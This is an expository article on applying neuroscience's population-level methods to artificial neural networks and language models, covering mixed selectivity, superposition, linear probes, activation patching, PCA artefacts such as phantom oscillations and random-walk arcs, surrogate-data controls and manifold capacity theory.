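# Population-level analysis from neuroscience applied to artificial neural networks

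## What does it mean for a computation to be spread over many units?

Population-level analysis is a family of methods for describing the joint activity of many neurons. Neuroscientists developed it because recordings of one neuron at a time often failed to account for what an animal perceived, remembered or did. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also applied such methods to artificial neural networks, the trained numerical systems behind modern language models. Researchers can inspect every number inside such a network, but most of the numbers are little easier to interpret individually than brain cells are. Researchers in both fields disagree about whether a description of joint activity explains how a system computes something or only summarises its activity.

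### Units and state space

An artificial neural network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output. A unit is one of those numbers, for example the output of one artificial neuron. The values of n units at one moment form an activation vector, x = (x1, …, xn). A population is a set of units that an analyst studies together. Its state space has one axis for each unit, so the population's activity at one moment is a point and its activity over time is a path.

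A population's activation vector has a direction and a length, which no single unit has. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, describe recordings from the inferotemporal cortex, a visual area, in which the vector's direction indicated which object was on the screen and its length predicted later memory for that object. The length is calculated from all the cells, including those that prefer other objects. Someone studying cells one by one would have had little reason to combine them.

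The analyst chooses which units belong to the population. The Transmitter's *The challenge of defining a neural population* calls the current grouping of brain cells largely arbitrary, since it depends mostly on how researchers measure them. In an artificial network, recording equipment doesn't limit the choice, but the analyst still has to decide whether to analyse one layer, one position in the text, or everything at once.

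### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps one activation vector, the hidden state, which it updates at each step. In the simplest version, the update is hₜ = f(W·hₜ₋₁ + U·xₜ + b), where xₜ is the current input, W and U are matrices of learned connection weights, b is a list of learned constants and f is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each unit. Everything the network retains from earlier in the sequence must be stored in that one vector. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that over a long text the network must compress or overwrite old information, and that the step-by-step order prevents efficient parallel training.

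A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, splits a text into tokens, which may be words or fragments of words, and processes their positions together. Each token gets a starting vector, and every layer adds its output to the vector at each position. This running vector is called the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The attention heads carry information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions available to it and adds a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions to the stream. The MLP works at each position separately. It multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix to get the inputs to a larger number of MLP neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each input, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to return to the size of the stream. After the last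 layer, another matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the residual stream as a sum. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the state after layer ℓ equals the starting vector plus everything the attention heads and MLPs have added through that layer. The sum lets researchers credit each component with a contribution, but the contributions are not independent because every component takes the accumulated stream as its input.

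### From tuning curves to populations

For much of the twentieth century, neuroscientists typically studied a neuron by asking what it responds to. They varied one property, such as the orientation of a bar on a screen, and plotted the neuron's average firing rate against it. This plot is called a tuning curve. If the curve had a sharp peak at vertical, they might call the neuron a "vertical-edge cell".

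Many tuning curves are broad, however, and firing is noisy. When a cell fires at half its maximum rate, the encoded value could be on either side of the cell's peak, and a second cell with a different peak shows which side. In population coding, the pattern of firing across many cells determines a value that no single cell does. Apostolos Georgopoulos and his colleagues described a well-known case in the 1980s in the motor cortex, where each cell fires most for arm movements in one preferred direction. They represented each cell as an arrow in its preferred direction, scaled by the cell's firing rate. The sum of these arrows, called the population vector, points roughly where the arm is going.

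The population doctrine holds that the population, rather than the neuron, is the fundamental unit of computation. This goes further than the account so far, which a defender of the single neuron could accept because each cell still has its own label. Ebitz and Hayden collect evidence for the doctrine, including the finding that cells with no detectable tuning to a variable can still contribute to the direction in state space that encodes it. For example, an untuned cell can share the background fluctuations of a tuned cell, so subtracting its activity from the tuned cell's leaves a cleaner signal. They also describe an experiment on attention in the visual area V4, in which the position of the population's activity along an "attention" direction predicted, trial by trial, how quickly and accurately an animal detected a faint change.

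### Two variables in three units

As a toy example of mixing, suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and three units compute u1 = A + B, u2 = A − B and u3 = AB.

| A | B | u1 | u2 | u3 | exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No single unit determines A on every input. When u1 is 1, either A or B could be on. When u2 is 0, A could be 0 or 1. u3 is 0 on three inputs, and A is 1 on only one of them. But u1 and u2 together determine both variables exactly, since A = (u1 + u2)/2 and B = (u1 − u2)/2. Each formula is a readout, a function (usually a weighted sum) that recovers a variable from population activity. An experimenter who recorded only u1 would find that it responds equally to both variables, and might wrongly conclude that the network does not distinguish between them.

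The third unit, u3, lets a linear readout compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1. No linear readout of u1 and u2 alone can do this. For any weighted sum w1·u1 + w2·u2 + c, the values for the inputs (0,0) and (1,1) add up to 2·w1 + 2c, and so do the values for (1,0) and (0,1). If a threshold separated the two pairs, the pair above it would have a larger total, so no threshold can separate them. Geometrically, the four states of u1 and u2 are the corners of a square, and exclusive-or groups opposite corners. Adding u3 lifts one corner out of the plane, and u1 − 2·u3 equals exclusive-or. Because the four states no longer lie in one plane, a weighted sum plus a constant can reproduce any of the sixteen yes-or-no functions of A and B.

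Neuroscientists say a unit has mixed selectivity when it responds to a combination of several variables rather than to one. The mixture is linear in u1 and u2 and nonlinear in u3. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* defines nonlinear mixing as an interaction effect, in which the response to two features together differs from the sum of the responses to each. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues studied such cells in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys during a memory task. According to *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, they found that nonlinear mixing gives the population code more dimensions, and the number of classifications a linear readout can make grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

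The same experiment linked dimensionality to behaviour. Rigotti's group estimated dimensionality by counting how many linear classifiers worked, and fewer worked on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. Ebitz and Hayden are cautious about this result because extra noise on error trials would also make classifiers fail. It is also uncertain how common nonlinear mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited amounts in both areas. The toy case proves that mixing can be useful, but it doesn't show that brains rely on it.

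### Two views of explanation

A researcher with a complete recording of a network and a list of all its connections would still have to decide what counts as explaining how it computes exclusive-or. In 2021 the philosopher David Barack and the neuroscientist John Krakauer described two answers they found implicit in their field. They named one after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflex circuits, and the other after John Hopfield, whose model networks store memories in collective activity.

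On the Sherringtonian view, we explain an ability by tracing signals from neuron to neuron, describing which cells connect to which, how strongly, and what each does to its input. On the Hopfieldian view, we start with a space of population states and describe movement within that space or the transformation of one space into another. The connections between neurons then explain, at a lower level, why the space has the shape it has. Proponents of both views accept that neurons matter and that populations exist, but they disagree about which facts an explanation should start from.

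When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, a Sherringtonian would say that motion-sensitive cells send evidence to other cells, which add it up until the total reaches a threshold. A Hopfieldian would reply that many of the supposed adding cells show no such build-up individually, although their combined activity does, and would describe the decision as a path along an "evidence" axis in state space. Barack and Krakauer favor the Hopfieldian view, partly because the number of dedicated circuits would grow without limit if each combination of meanings needed its own.

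*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) adds the case of the worm *C. elegans*, where a full map of the neurons and their connections was not enough to explain behaviour. This is good evidence that wiring alone is too little, but not evidence that a population description would be enough. Whether it would be has received less scrutiny than the popularity of such descriptions might suggest. *Population-Level Representations and Computations Afford Causal Explanations* (2026) answers yes in its title, and notes that philosophers have paid little attention to the explanatory status of these models.

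*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) brought the Hopfieldian view into AI interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. The paper compares mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network into circuits of connected parts, to Sherrington's approach, and representation engineering to Hopfield's. In the basic procedure, the researcher writes stimuli that differ in some concept, such as honesty, records the network's activity on them, and fits a linear model to that activity. One option is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the orthogonal directions along which activity varies most. The result is a direction in state space. Projecting new activity onto this direction monitors the concept, and adding the direction to the activity can change what the model writes. Such methods raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test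 built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over the model's unaided accuracy.

Zou and colleagues' practical result is stronger than their argument against circuits. They argue that a purely circuit-based account is incompatible with the fact that networks can keep working after whole layers are removed, but a network with several redundant circuits would also survive the loss of one. Their approach was also less new to machine learning than they suggested. Barez and colleagues note that in 1991 Jeffrey Elman applied PCA to a recurrent network's hidden states and followed their path as the network processed a sentence word by word.

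Research on artificial neural networks also borrowed only part of the population-level approach from neuroscience. A direction for honesty locates the concept in state space but doesn't explain what moves the activity there. *Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View* (2024) does describe reasoning as movement between representation spaces, but it keeps only the first principal component in each selected layer, so each space is one-dimensional.

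### Why single units in language models are hard to read

Mechanistic interpretability has also moved away from studying single neurons. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2023 study in which GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of what activates each neuron in the much smaller GPT-2. The descriptions tracked the real activity well for more than 1,000 neurons, with a correlation of at least 0.8, but not for the vast majority. Some MLP neurons are fairly easy to interpret, such as the heuristic neurons that respond to a simple input pattern and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit it. But many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that neuroscientists usually call this mixed selectivity. The difference is largely in attitude, since neuroscientists tend to ask what mixing makes possible,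 while interpretability researchers tend to treat it as an obstacle.

We have even less reason to expect each coordinate of the residual stream to mean something on its own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why, using word vectors as an example. If we multiply all the vectors by an invertible matrix and multiply the weights that receive them by its inverse, every coordinate changes but the model computes exactly what it did before. Such a space has no privileged basis. An MLP layer has one because its nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

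Even there, neurons can be polysemantic without causing interference. In the plane of u1 and u2, A has the direction (1, 1) and B the direction (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so neither variable affects the readout of the other, even though both units respond to both variables. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a 45-degree rotation of this kind to distinguish polysemanticity, which depends on the choice of axes, from superposition, which does not.

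Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, a readout along one also picks up a little of every other active feature. This interference is seldom a problem if features are sparse, meaning rarely active. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions and recover them. When the features were not sparse, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

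In an even smaller example from Shi and colleagues, one unit stores two independent features as h = f1 − f2, where each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The positive part of h serves as the estimate of f1, and the positive part of −h as the estimate of f2. These estimates are wrong only when both features are on, which has probability p². Each estimate explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of its feature's variance, which approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The best linear readout explains exactly half, however rare the features are. A linear readout can therefore get a mediocre score on a feature that a nonlinear readout recovers almost perfectly.

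Researchers don't yet know how much of the polysemanticity in real language models comes from superposition. Barez and colleagues call the superposition explanation a hypothesis, and cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

If superposition is the cause, it makes sense to search for the features directly. Sparse dictionary learning approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions from a long learned list, with only a few nonzero weights for each input. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that expands the activity into many more numbers than there are units, keeps most of them at zero, and reconstructs the original activity from the rest. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) classes superposition as a subtype of distributed representation and describes dictionary learning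 as a way to decode it. A dictionary feature is thus a pattern over many units, although researchers tend to treat it like a single neuron, with its own label and connections.

It is harder to know whether the learned directions reflect the network's structure or are artifacts of the method. Shi and colleagues cite a control in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. An autoencoder can also score well while splitting one feature into several.

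### Present, used, explained

Much confusion about these methods comes from treating three different claims as one: that a population of units contains information, that the network uses that information, and that someone has explained the computation.

A linear probe is a readout that a researcher fits to activation vectors from inputs with known labels and then tests on new inputs. Keller and Eisenmann call the method essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, which decodes information from brain scans. However, a scanner averages hundreds of thousands of neurons in each voxel, whereas the activation of each unit in a network can be read exactly. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that separates true from false statements with 94% accuracy, using activity from layer 12 of the language model Llama-3-8B. They infer that the model determines whether a statement is true by its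 early to middle layers. The accuracy alone supports only the weaker claim that truth is linearly readable at that layer for statements of the kind tested. Ebitz and Hayden make the same point about brains. The value of an option can be decoded from many regions, but this information could be a by-product of whatever computations execute the choice.

Testing whether a network uses information requires intervening on its activity. Ablation removes a unit, component or direction, for instance by setting it to zero, and measures the change in output. Activation patching replaces part of the network's activity on one input with activity from another input and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Suppose that the toy network's output is u1 − 2·u3 and that a probe recovers A perfectly from the three units. If u2 is set to zero, A can no longer be recovered on some inputs, but the output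 doesn't change, so the population contains information that the network does not use.

If we run the network on (1,0) and patch in activity from (1,1), patching u1 alone gives an output of 2, and patching u3 alone gives −1. No real input produces either value. Patching both gives 0, the correct answer for (1,1). Intervening on one unit at a time can push a population into states it never otherwise enters, and the results may then be a poor guide to how the network normally works. Barez and colleagues review further difficulties in large networks: an experiment may find one causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, and correctly locating the source of a behaviour does not guarantee that we can control it.

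Showing that a pattern of activity affects a model's output still does not explain how the model produces that output. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) describes how adding an "antonym" vector to a language model's activity on the word "good" yields "bad", while adding a "Spanish" vector yields "bueno". The vectors change the output, but the steering experiment does not explain how the later layers use the same antonym vector to produce the right antonym for each of many different words.

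The toy network has the same gap. Patching establishes that u1 and u3 together fix the answer, but nothing so far explains how u3 comes to equal the product AB, which is the hard part of exclusive-or. One possible mechanism is a unit that receives A + B − 1 and replaces negative values with zero, which gives AB on all four inputs. If that is how the network works, changing the constant from −1 to −2 should keep u3 at zero on every input and make the answer wrong only for (1,1). Shi and colleagues put this sort of test at the top of a six-level scale of claims about features, where an account must correctly predict the effects of changes it was not fitted to. The lowest level requires only that some decoder beat a prediction made without the activity.

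## What does dimensionality reduction show, and when does it mislead?

We can draw the state space of a three-unit network, but one layer of the language model Llama 3 has 4,096 coordinates. Researchers usually replace each state with two or three numbers and plot those. Methods for doing this are called dimensionality reduction, and many of the rings, arcs and helices that researchers have reported inside neural networks first appeared in such plots. Some of these shapes reflect how a network represents something, but others would appear for almost any data that change gradually.

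### Principal component analysis

Suppose we record n units on P inputs, or at P moments in time, and write the results as a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit. PCA then takes four steps:

1. Subtract each column's mean, so that the cloud of states has its centre at the origin. Call the result X.
2. Compute the covariance matrix, C = XᵀX/(P − 1). Its diagonal holds the variance of each unit, and the other entries show which units tend to rise and fall together.
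3. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions v for which Cv = λv. The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the activity along v.
4. Project the states onto these directions. The product Xv gives the position of every state along v.

Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, describe the first principal component as the direction of greatest variance, the second as the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The fraction of variance explained by a component is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Marchetti (2026), in *Beyond Explained Variance*, equivalently defines the first m components as those that span the flat m-dimensional space closest to the data, and gives the squared error from keeping only those components as the sum of the eigenvalues left out.

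For the four states of the toy network with units u1, u2 and u3, the components explain 54%, 42% and 4% of the variance. The first is u1 mixed with about half as much u3, and the second is u2 alone. A plot of the first two components would show 96% of the variance, but no linear readout of the plotted positions could compute exclusive-or.

PCA also ignores what the inputs were, so a component need not correspond to a single variable. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) measures this in recordings from a touch-memory task. The paper divides the variance of each neuron or component among four sources (time, stimulus, decision, and stimulus-decision interaction) and takes the largest share, which can range from 0.25 (an even mix) to 1 (a single source). The average was 0.55 for single neurons and 0.76 for the first 15 principal components.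 A variant of PCA that uses task labels to separate the sources reached 0.97.

### Counting dimensions

To say how many dimensions a population uses, researchers often count the components needed to explain a fixed share of the variance. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, give 80% as a common threshold, but it differs between studies. The participation ratio needs no threshold:

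PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is D. For eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1, it is 10²/(64 + 1 + 1), or about 1.5. For the same data, an 80% threshold gives one dimension and a 90% threshold gives two.

The participation ratio is very sensitive to the amount of data. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that, under some simplifying assumptions, the measured ratio follows roughly

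1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/n + 1/PR(true)

If the true dimensionality is 50 and we use 50 inputs and a very large number of units, we can expect to measure about 25. The estimate is too low because the usual formula includes products in which an input or a unit is paired with itself. Chun and colleagues' corrected estimator averages only over distinct inputs and distinct units. They tried both on Llama 3, with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. When they used a tenth of the sentences, the usual formula gave values that were far too low at every layer, but it still showed dimensionality rising towards the middle layers and then falling.

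Noise has the opposite effect and raises the estimate. If a population has 100 units and noise adds 0.1 to every eigenvalue, the participation ratio in our example with eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1 rises from 1.5 to 5.8. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that this can distort comparisons between models. The paper measures the dimensionality of each token's average state over many contexts, so variation between contexts acts as noise. That variation differed by a factor of seven hundred between training runs, and better models have more of it. Ranking models by participation ratio could therefore partly rank them by noise. The paper's remedy is to split the contexts into two halves and use the covariance between the halves, in which independent noise averages out.

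### Curved data

Points spread evenly around a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), have a variance of 1/2 along each axis, so PCA needs both axes to describe them and the participation ratio is 2. But the angle θ alone identifies any point. Jazayeri and Ostojic call the number of dimensions of the flat space needed to contain the points the embedding dimension, and the number of independent variables needed to identify a point the intrinsic dimension. Bending the circle out of its plane raises the embedding dimension but leaves the intrinsic dimension at one. In an example they describe from mice, the activity of head-direction cells in the thalamus formed a ring. Position on the ring matched the direction of the animal's head, but the ring was twisted like an elastic band, so its embedding dimension was much larger than one.

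An autoencoder can follow such a curve. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, an ordinary one uses an encoder network to compress each state into a few numbers and a decoder network to reconstruct the state from them. If both networks are linear, the best they can do is recover the space spanned by the first principal components. With nonlinear layers, they can describe each state on a long, winding curve by its position along the curve.

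This flexibility makes the result harder to check. Many codes fit equally well because the decoder can undo stretching of the learned coordinate, so distances along that coordinate mean little. A sufficiently flexible decoder can also pass a curve through any finite set of points. A principal component is a single direction that we can add to a network's activity or remove from it, whereas the direction of a nonlinear coordinate usually changes from state to state. *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) suggests, as a compromise, using PCA to find a flat space with enough dimensions to contain the manifold, then using a nonlinear method within it.

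Marchetti's main example shows how much a result can depend on the analyst's choices. The data are nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth. Two components explain about 94% of the variance, and a plot of them seems to show a cluster. Marchetti argues that the data really form a ring with an intrinsic dimension of one, based on t-SNE, which draws a map that keeps near neighbours close, and persistent homology, which detects loops that last over a wide range of distance scales. However, the ring is clear only when Marchetti measures distance by the angle between two data points and ignores their lengths. Ignoring lengths turns any centred cloud that lies close to a plane and surrounds the origin into a circle, even if the cloud is a filled disc. Since two components explain nearly all the variance here, the choice of distance may have created the ring.

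### Oscillations that are not in the data

In 2023 Maxwell Shinn showed that PCA can produce oscillating components from data that do not oscillate. These "phantom oscillations" appear when signals are smooth in time or space, or when different units carry shifted copies of the same signal. In a commentary on Shinn's article, Dyer and Kording note that a version of this was familiar from early work on vision, where PCA of natural images gave wave-like components.

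The reason is easiest to see for smoothness. When we follow a population over time, the time courses of its principal components are eigenvectors of XXᵀ, the matrix of products between moments. Suppose that the entry for two moments depends only on the gap g between them, as c(g). If we multiply this matrix by a cosine wave then, ignoring the ends of the recording, the result at time t is

Σ c(g)·cos(ω(t + g)) = cos(ωt) · Σ c(g)·cos(ωg)

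because the sine terms for g and −g cancel. The wave keeps its shape and only changes in size, so it is an eigenvector. Its eigenvalue is the variance at that frequency. Smooth data have most of their variance at low frequencies, so the slowest waves become the first components. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives a corresponding result for physical systems whose statistics are the same at every site of a grid. Nothing in the argument requires any single recording to oscillate.

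Time shifts between units also create extra components. Suppose every unit has the same bump of activity, f(t), but each has its own small delay δ. Then f(t − δ) ≈ f(t) − δ·f′(t), so PCA produces a second component shaped like the slope of the bump, which is positive and then negative. Larger delays add a second-derivative term, which changes sign once more. Someone looking at the plots might mistake these components for several stages of a computation, although the population carries one signal with a range of delays.

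Neither argument depends on time. The same components can appear when we order states by position in a text, or when we order a network's vectors for the numbers 1 to 100, if neighbouring numbers have similar vectors.

### Random walks

A token's path through the residual stream is a running sum of the layers' outputs. The simplest running sum is a random walk, in which the steps are independent. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) worked out what PCA does to a random walk.

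The steps of a random walk are almost perpendicular to one another and almost equal in length when the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance between any two points on the walk is then roughly proportional to the number of steps between them, whichever steps the walk took. The positions that PCA assigns depend only on the distances between points, so every such walk gives nearly the same plot.

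To find the plot, take the matrix of products between the walk's states. Apart from one corner, its inverse has 2 on the diagonal and −1 on either side. Multiplying a cosine wave by this inverse gives

2cos(ωt) − cos(ω(t − 1)) − cos(ω(t + 1)) = 2(1 − cos ω)·cos(ωt)

so cosine waves are again the eigenvectors. (Centring the data makes no difference in a long walk, because these waves average to zero.) The k-th component follows cos(πkt/T), and its eigenvalue is 1/[2(1 − cos(πk/T))], or about T²/(π²k²) when T is large. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, the k-th component's share of the variance is

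6/(π²k²)

The first component explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. The participation ratio of these eigenvalues is exactly 2.5, even though each step of the walk goes in a new direction, nearly perpendicular to all the others. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the formula.

The first component follows half a cosine wave, from one extreme to the other, while the second follows a whole wave. Plotting one against the other gives a parabola, because cos 2φ = 2cos²φ − 1. Higher components give more intricate Lissajous curves, which are formed by combining oscillations at right angles.

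Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the weights of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, during training. They found that the plotted paths looked much like those of a random walk, except that the first principal component explained even more of the variance. They took this to mean that the weights also drifted in a consistent direction.

The forum post *The purposeful drunkard* applies the same warning to activity. It describes plots of a network's layers in which one component grew steadily with depth and another peaked in the middle layers and returned to its starting level. The first two components of a random walk look the same, although people had interpreted the plots as showing two separate behaviours. The main condition for this resemblance is that the walk has many more dimensions than steps. A language model easily meets it, since it may have thousands of coordinates and only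 a few dozen layers. Apparent rotations in the residual stream may also be artefacts of this kind.

The post then says that random-walk behaviour means the analyst has found no pattern in how the layers process data. This is true of the plot, but the layers may still be doing something systematic. The derivation needs only steps that are roughly perpendicular and similar in length, so we would get the same arc if each layer did its own useful job and wrote the result in a new direction.

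### Evidence that a curve is real

One commenter on the post argued that these curves can still be informative because, when a process develops in stages, the first component tends to act as a "developmental clock" and the second tends to turn at the midpoint of development, which may be far from the midpoint in time. The commenter had seen this in several systems but had only part of a proof, and urged caution. Even if the claim is right, a random walk whose steps shrink over time will also turn early. The position of the turn can therefore suggest when the activity was changing fastest, but not what purpose the change served.

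Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in more detail in *From Neurons to Neutrons*. They trained small networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The networks learned a vector for each number, and the vectors for successive numbers formed a helix when plotted on their first three components. Smooth, ordered data like this can produce phantom oscillations, so they looked for evidence of whether the helix was real or an artifact.

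They first set all but the leading components at a given layer to zero, converted the result back to the original coordinates and ran the rest of the network. Keeping a fairly small number of components preserved most of the accuracy. This shows that the network can work with those directions alone, but it does little to rule out an artefact. The leading components of smooth data do contain most of the variance, but the shape they trace may still be an artefact.

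The second piece of evidence is better. Phantom oscillations have a characteristic order, with one frequency per component and the slowest waves first. Kitouni and colleagues plotted the first two components for proton number and found that even and odd numbers separated. A pattern that alternates with each number is the fastest oscillation possible, so smoothness would put it in the last component. The separation also makes physical sense, because the standard formula for binding energy includes a term that depends on whether the numbers of protons and neutrons are even or odd.

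They also fitted a mathematical helix to the vectors and changed its parameters. Lengthening the helix moved the predictions by a constant amount, and widening it sharpened the downward arcs in the predicted energies. So the network's output depends on the geometry in a regular way. But they fitted the helix to the part of the plot that looked most like one, so it is unclear how well it describes the remaining numbers.

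### Controls

The most direct check for an artefact is to run the same analysis on surrogate data, which share the simple properties of the real data but lack the structure in question. To match smoothness, we can take the Fourier transform of each unit's activity, keep the amplitude at every frequency, randomise the phases and transform back. If the surrogates give the same arcs as the real data, smoothness is enough to explain the arcs. *Spatially Masked Regression Reveals Local and Distributed Predictability in Electrophysiological Recordings* (2026) uses surrogates of this kind for brain recordings. A comparable test for a path through the layers of a transformer would keep the length of each layer's update and choose its direction at random.

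The result of a surrogate test depends on what the surrogates preserve. One commenter on *The purposeful drunkard* suggested permuting the data to break up its correlations and comparing the eigenvalues. If the permutation scrambles the order of each unit's activity separately, it also destroys the smoothness, and the test would find significant structure in an ordinary random walk.

Neuroscientists often use a stricter method from Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham, which generates surrogate data that are as random as possible while keeping the original's average covariances. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* describes three versions, which preserve the covariances across time alone, across time and neurons, or across time, neurons and stimuli. The method is particularly useful for testing claims about rotation, because Dyer and Kording cite evidence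 that jPCA, a variant of PCA designed to find rotations, can find them where none exist. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* compared its jPCA results with those from 1,000 surrogate datasets. Rotations that were significant in the full population stopped being significant when the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match the number of muscle signals. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a structure is absent when there are few signals.

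A second check is to fit the components on some inputs and measure how much variance the same directions explain on others. Bonner Lab's *Dealing with noisy data* uses this kind of cross-validation to find signals regardless of how much variance they have. The held-out data should be whole sequences rather than scattered moments, because a moment left out of a smooth path lies close to neighbours that were kept in. Two independent random walks in a high-dimensional space give the same arc but along almost perpendicular directions, so components fitted to one will explain very little of the variance in the other. Held-out data are less helpful for detecting phantom oscillations caused by shifts, because the extra components will still transfer well if each unit's delay stays the same from one sequence to the next.

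The remaining check is to intervene. Kitouni and colleagues moved a vector across a grid of positions in the plane of two components, held the other components at their average values, and recorded the network's prediction at each position. This maps how the output depends on the plotted coordinates. If the shape in the plot matters, the output should change in an orderly way along it. A fair comparison is to move the activity equally far along other directions with similar variance. A random direction is less useful because, in a large network, it usually lies almost entirely outside the few directions in which activity normally varies, so a lack of effect along it tells us little.

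## How does the shape of a population's activity decide what can be read from it?

A ring or a helix in a plot is hard to interpret partly because nothing connects the shape to a task. Manifold capacity theory connects shape to one kind of task, sorting inputs into classes with a linear readout. For each class, the theory takes the set of states a population enters, and it uses the size, dimension and arrangement of these sets to predict how many classes a readout can tell apart.

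### Separating points

Suppose we have P points in a state space of N dimensions and give each one a random label, plus or minus. A linear readout separates them if some weighted sum is positive for every plus and negative for every minus. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many of the 2^P possible labellings a readout can separate. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, build their theory on this count:

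2 · [C(P − 1, 0) + C(P − 1, 1) + … + C(P − 1, N − 1)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The count holds as long as every set of N or fewer points is linearly independent.

We can check this count on the toy network with units u1, u2 and u3. A readout with a constant term acts as if it had one extra unit that always equals 1, so N = 3 for u1 and u2. With four states, the readout can produce 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The two missing ones are exclusive-or and its opposite. Adding u3 raises N to 4 and the count to 16.

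Dividing the count by 2^P gives the probability that a random labelling is separable. This equals the probability of getting fewer than N heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin, so it is exactly one half when P = 2N. In a large population, the probability drops sharply as P passes 2N. With 1,000 units, a linear readout can separate about 99% of the labellings of 1,900 points, but under 2% of the labellings of 2,100. A linear readout can therefore separate about two randomly labelled points per dimension.

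### From points to clouds

A network responds differently to different pictures of a dog. Its responses to one class form a cloud in state space, which neuroscientists call an object manifold. A readout that recognises the class must put the whole cloud on one side of its dividing plane. The manifold capacity, α, is the largest ratio of classes to dimensions, P/N, at which a readout can separate most random labellings of the classes. If every cloud is a single point, α is 2.

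At the opposite extreme, Chung and colleagues stretch each cloud until it fills a flat space of D dimensions. A readout's output has the same sign throughout such a space only if it doesn't change along any of the D directions. If the P spaces have unrelated orientations, this requirement removes PD dimensions, leaving N − PD to separate the classes. Setting P = 2(N − PD) gives α = 2/(1 + 2D), or about 0.095 when D is 10.

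Real clouds fall between these extremes, and some of their points matter more than others. The dividing plane that leaves the widest gap depends on at most one point from each cloud, called its anchor point, which may lie between the recorded states. If the other classes move or change labels, the anchor point moves too. The theory defines the cloud's radius and dimension by averaging over these changes:

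- The radius R is the root-mean-square distance from the cloud's centre to its anchor point, measured in units of the centre's distance from the origin.
- The dimension D is the average of (t·s)². Here t is a vector of independent standard normal numbers that stands for the influence of all the other classes, and s is the unit vector from the centre towards the resulting anchor point.

For a ball, these are usually the ordinary radius and dimension. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes the radius as a noise-to-signal ratio and the dimension as the degrees of freedom of the variation within a class.

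In a space of D dimensions, a typical random weight vector has a length of about √D, so the weighted sum changes by about R√D between the centre of a ball and its edge. To keep the whole ball on one side, the plane must clear the centre by that much. After we allow for the length of the states themselves, √(1 + R²), the required margin is

κ = R√D / √(1 + R²)

Elizabeth Gardner had already found the capacity for points that must clear the plane by a margin. Its inverse is the average of (κ − t)² over a standard normal t, counting only values of t below κ. When κ is large, the capacity is close to 1/κ², which gives

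α ≈ (1 + R⁻²)/D

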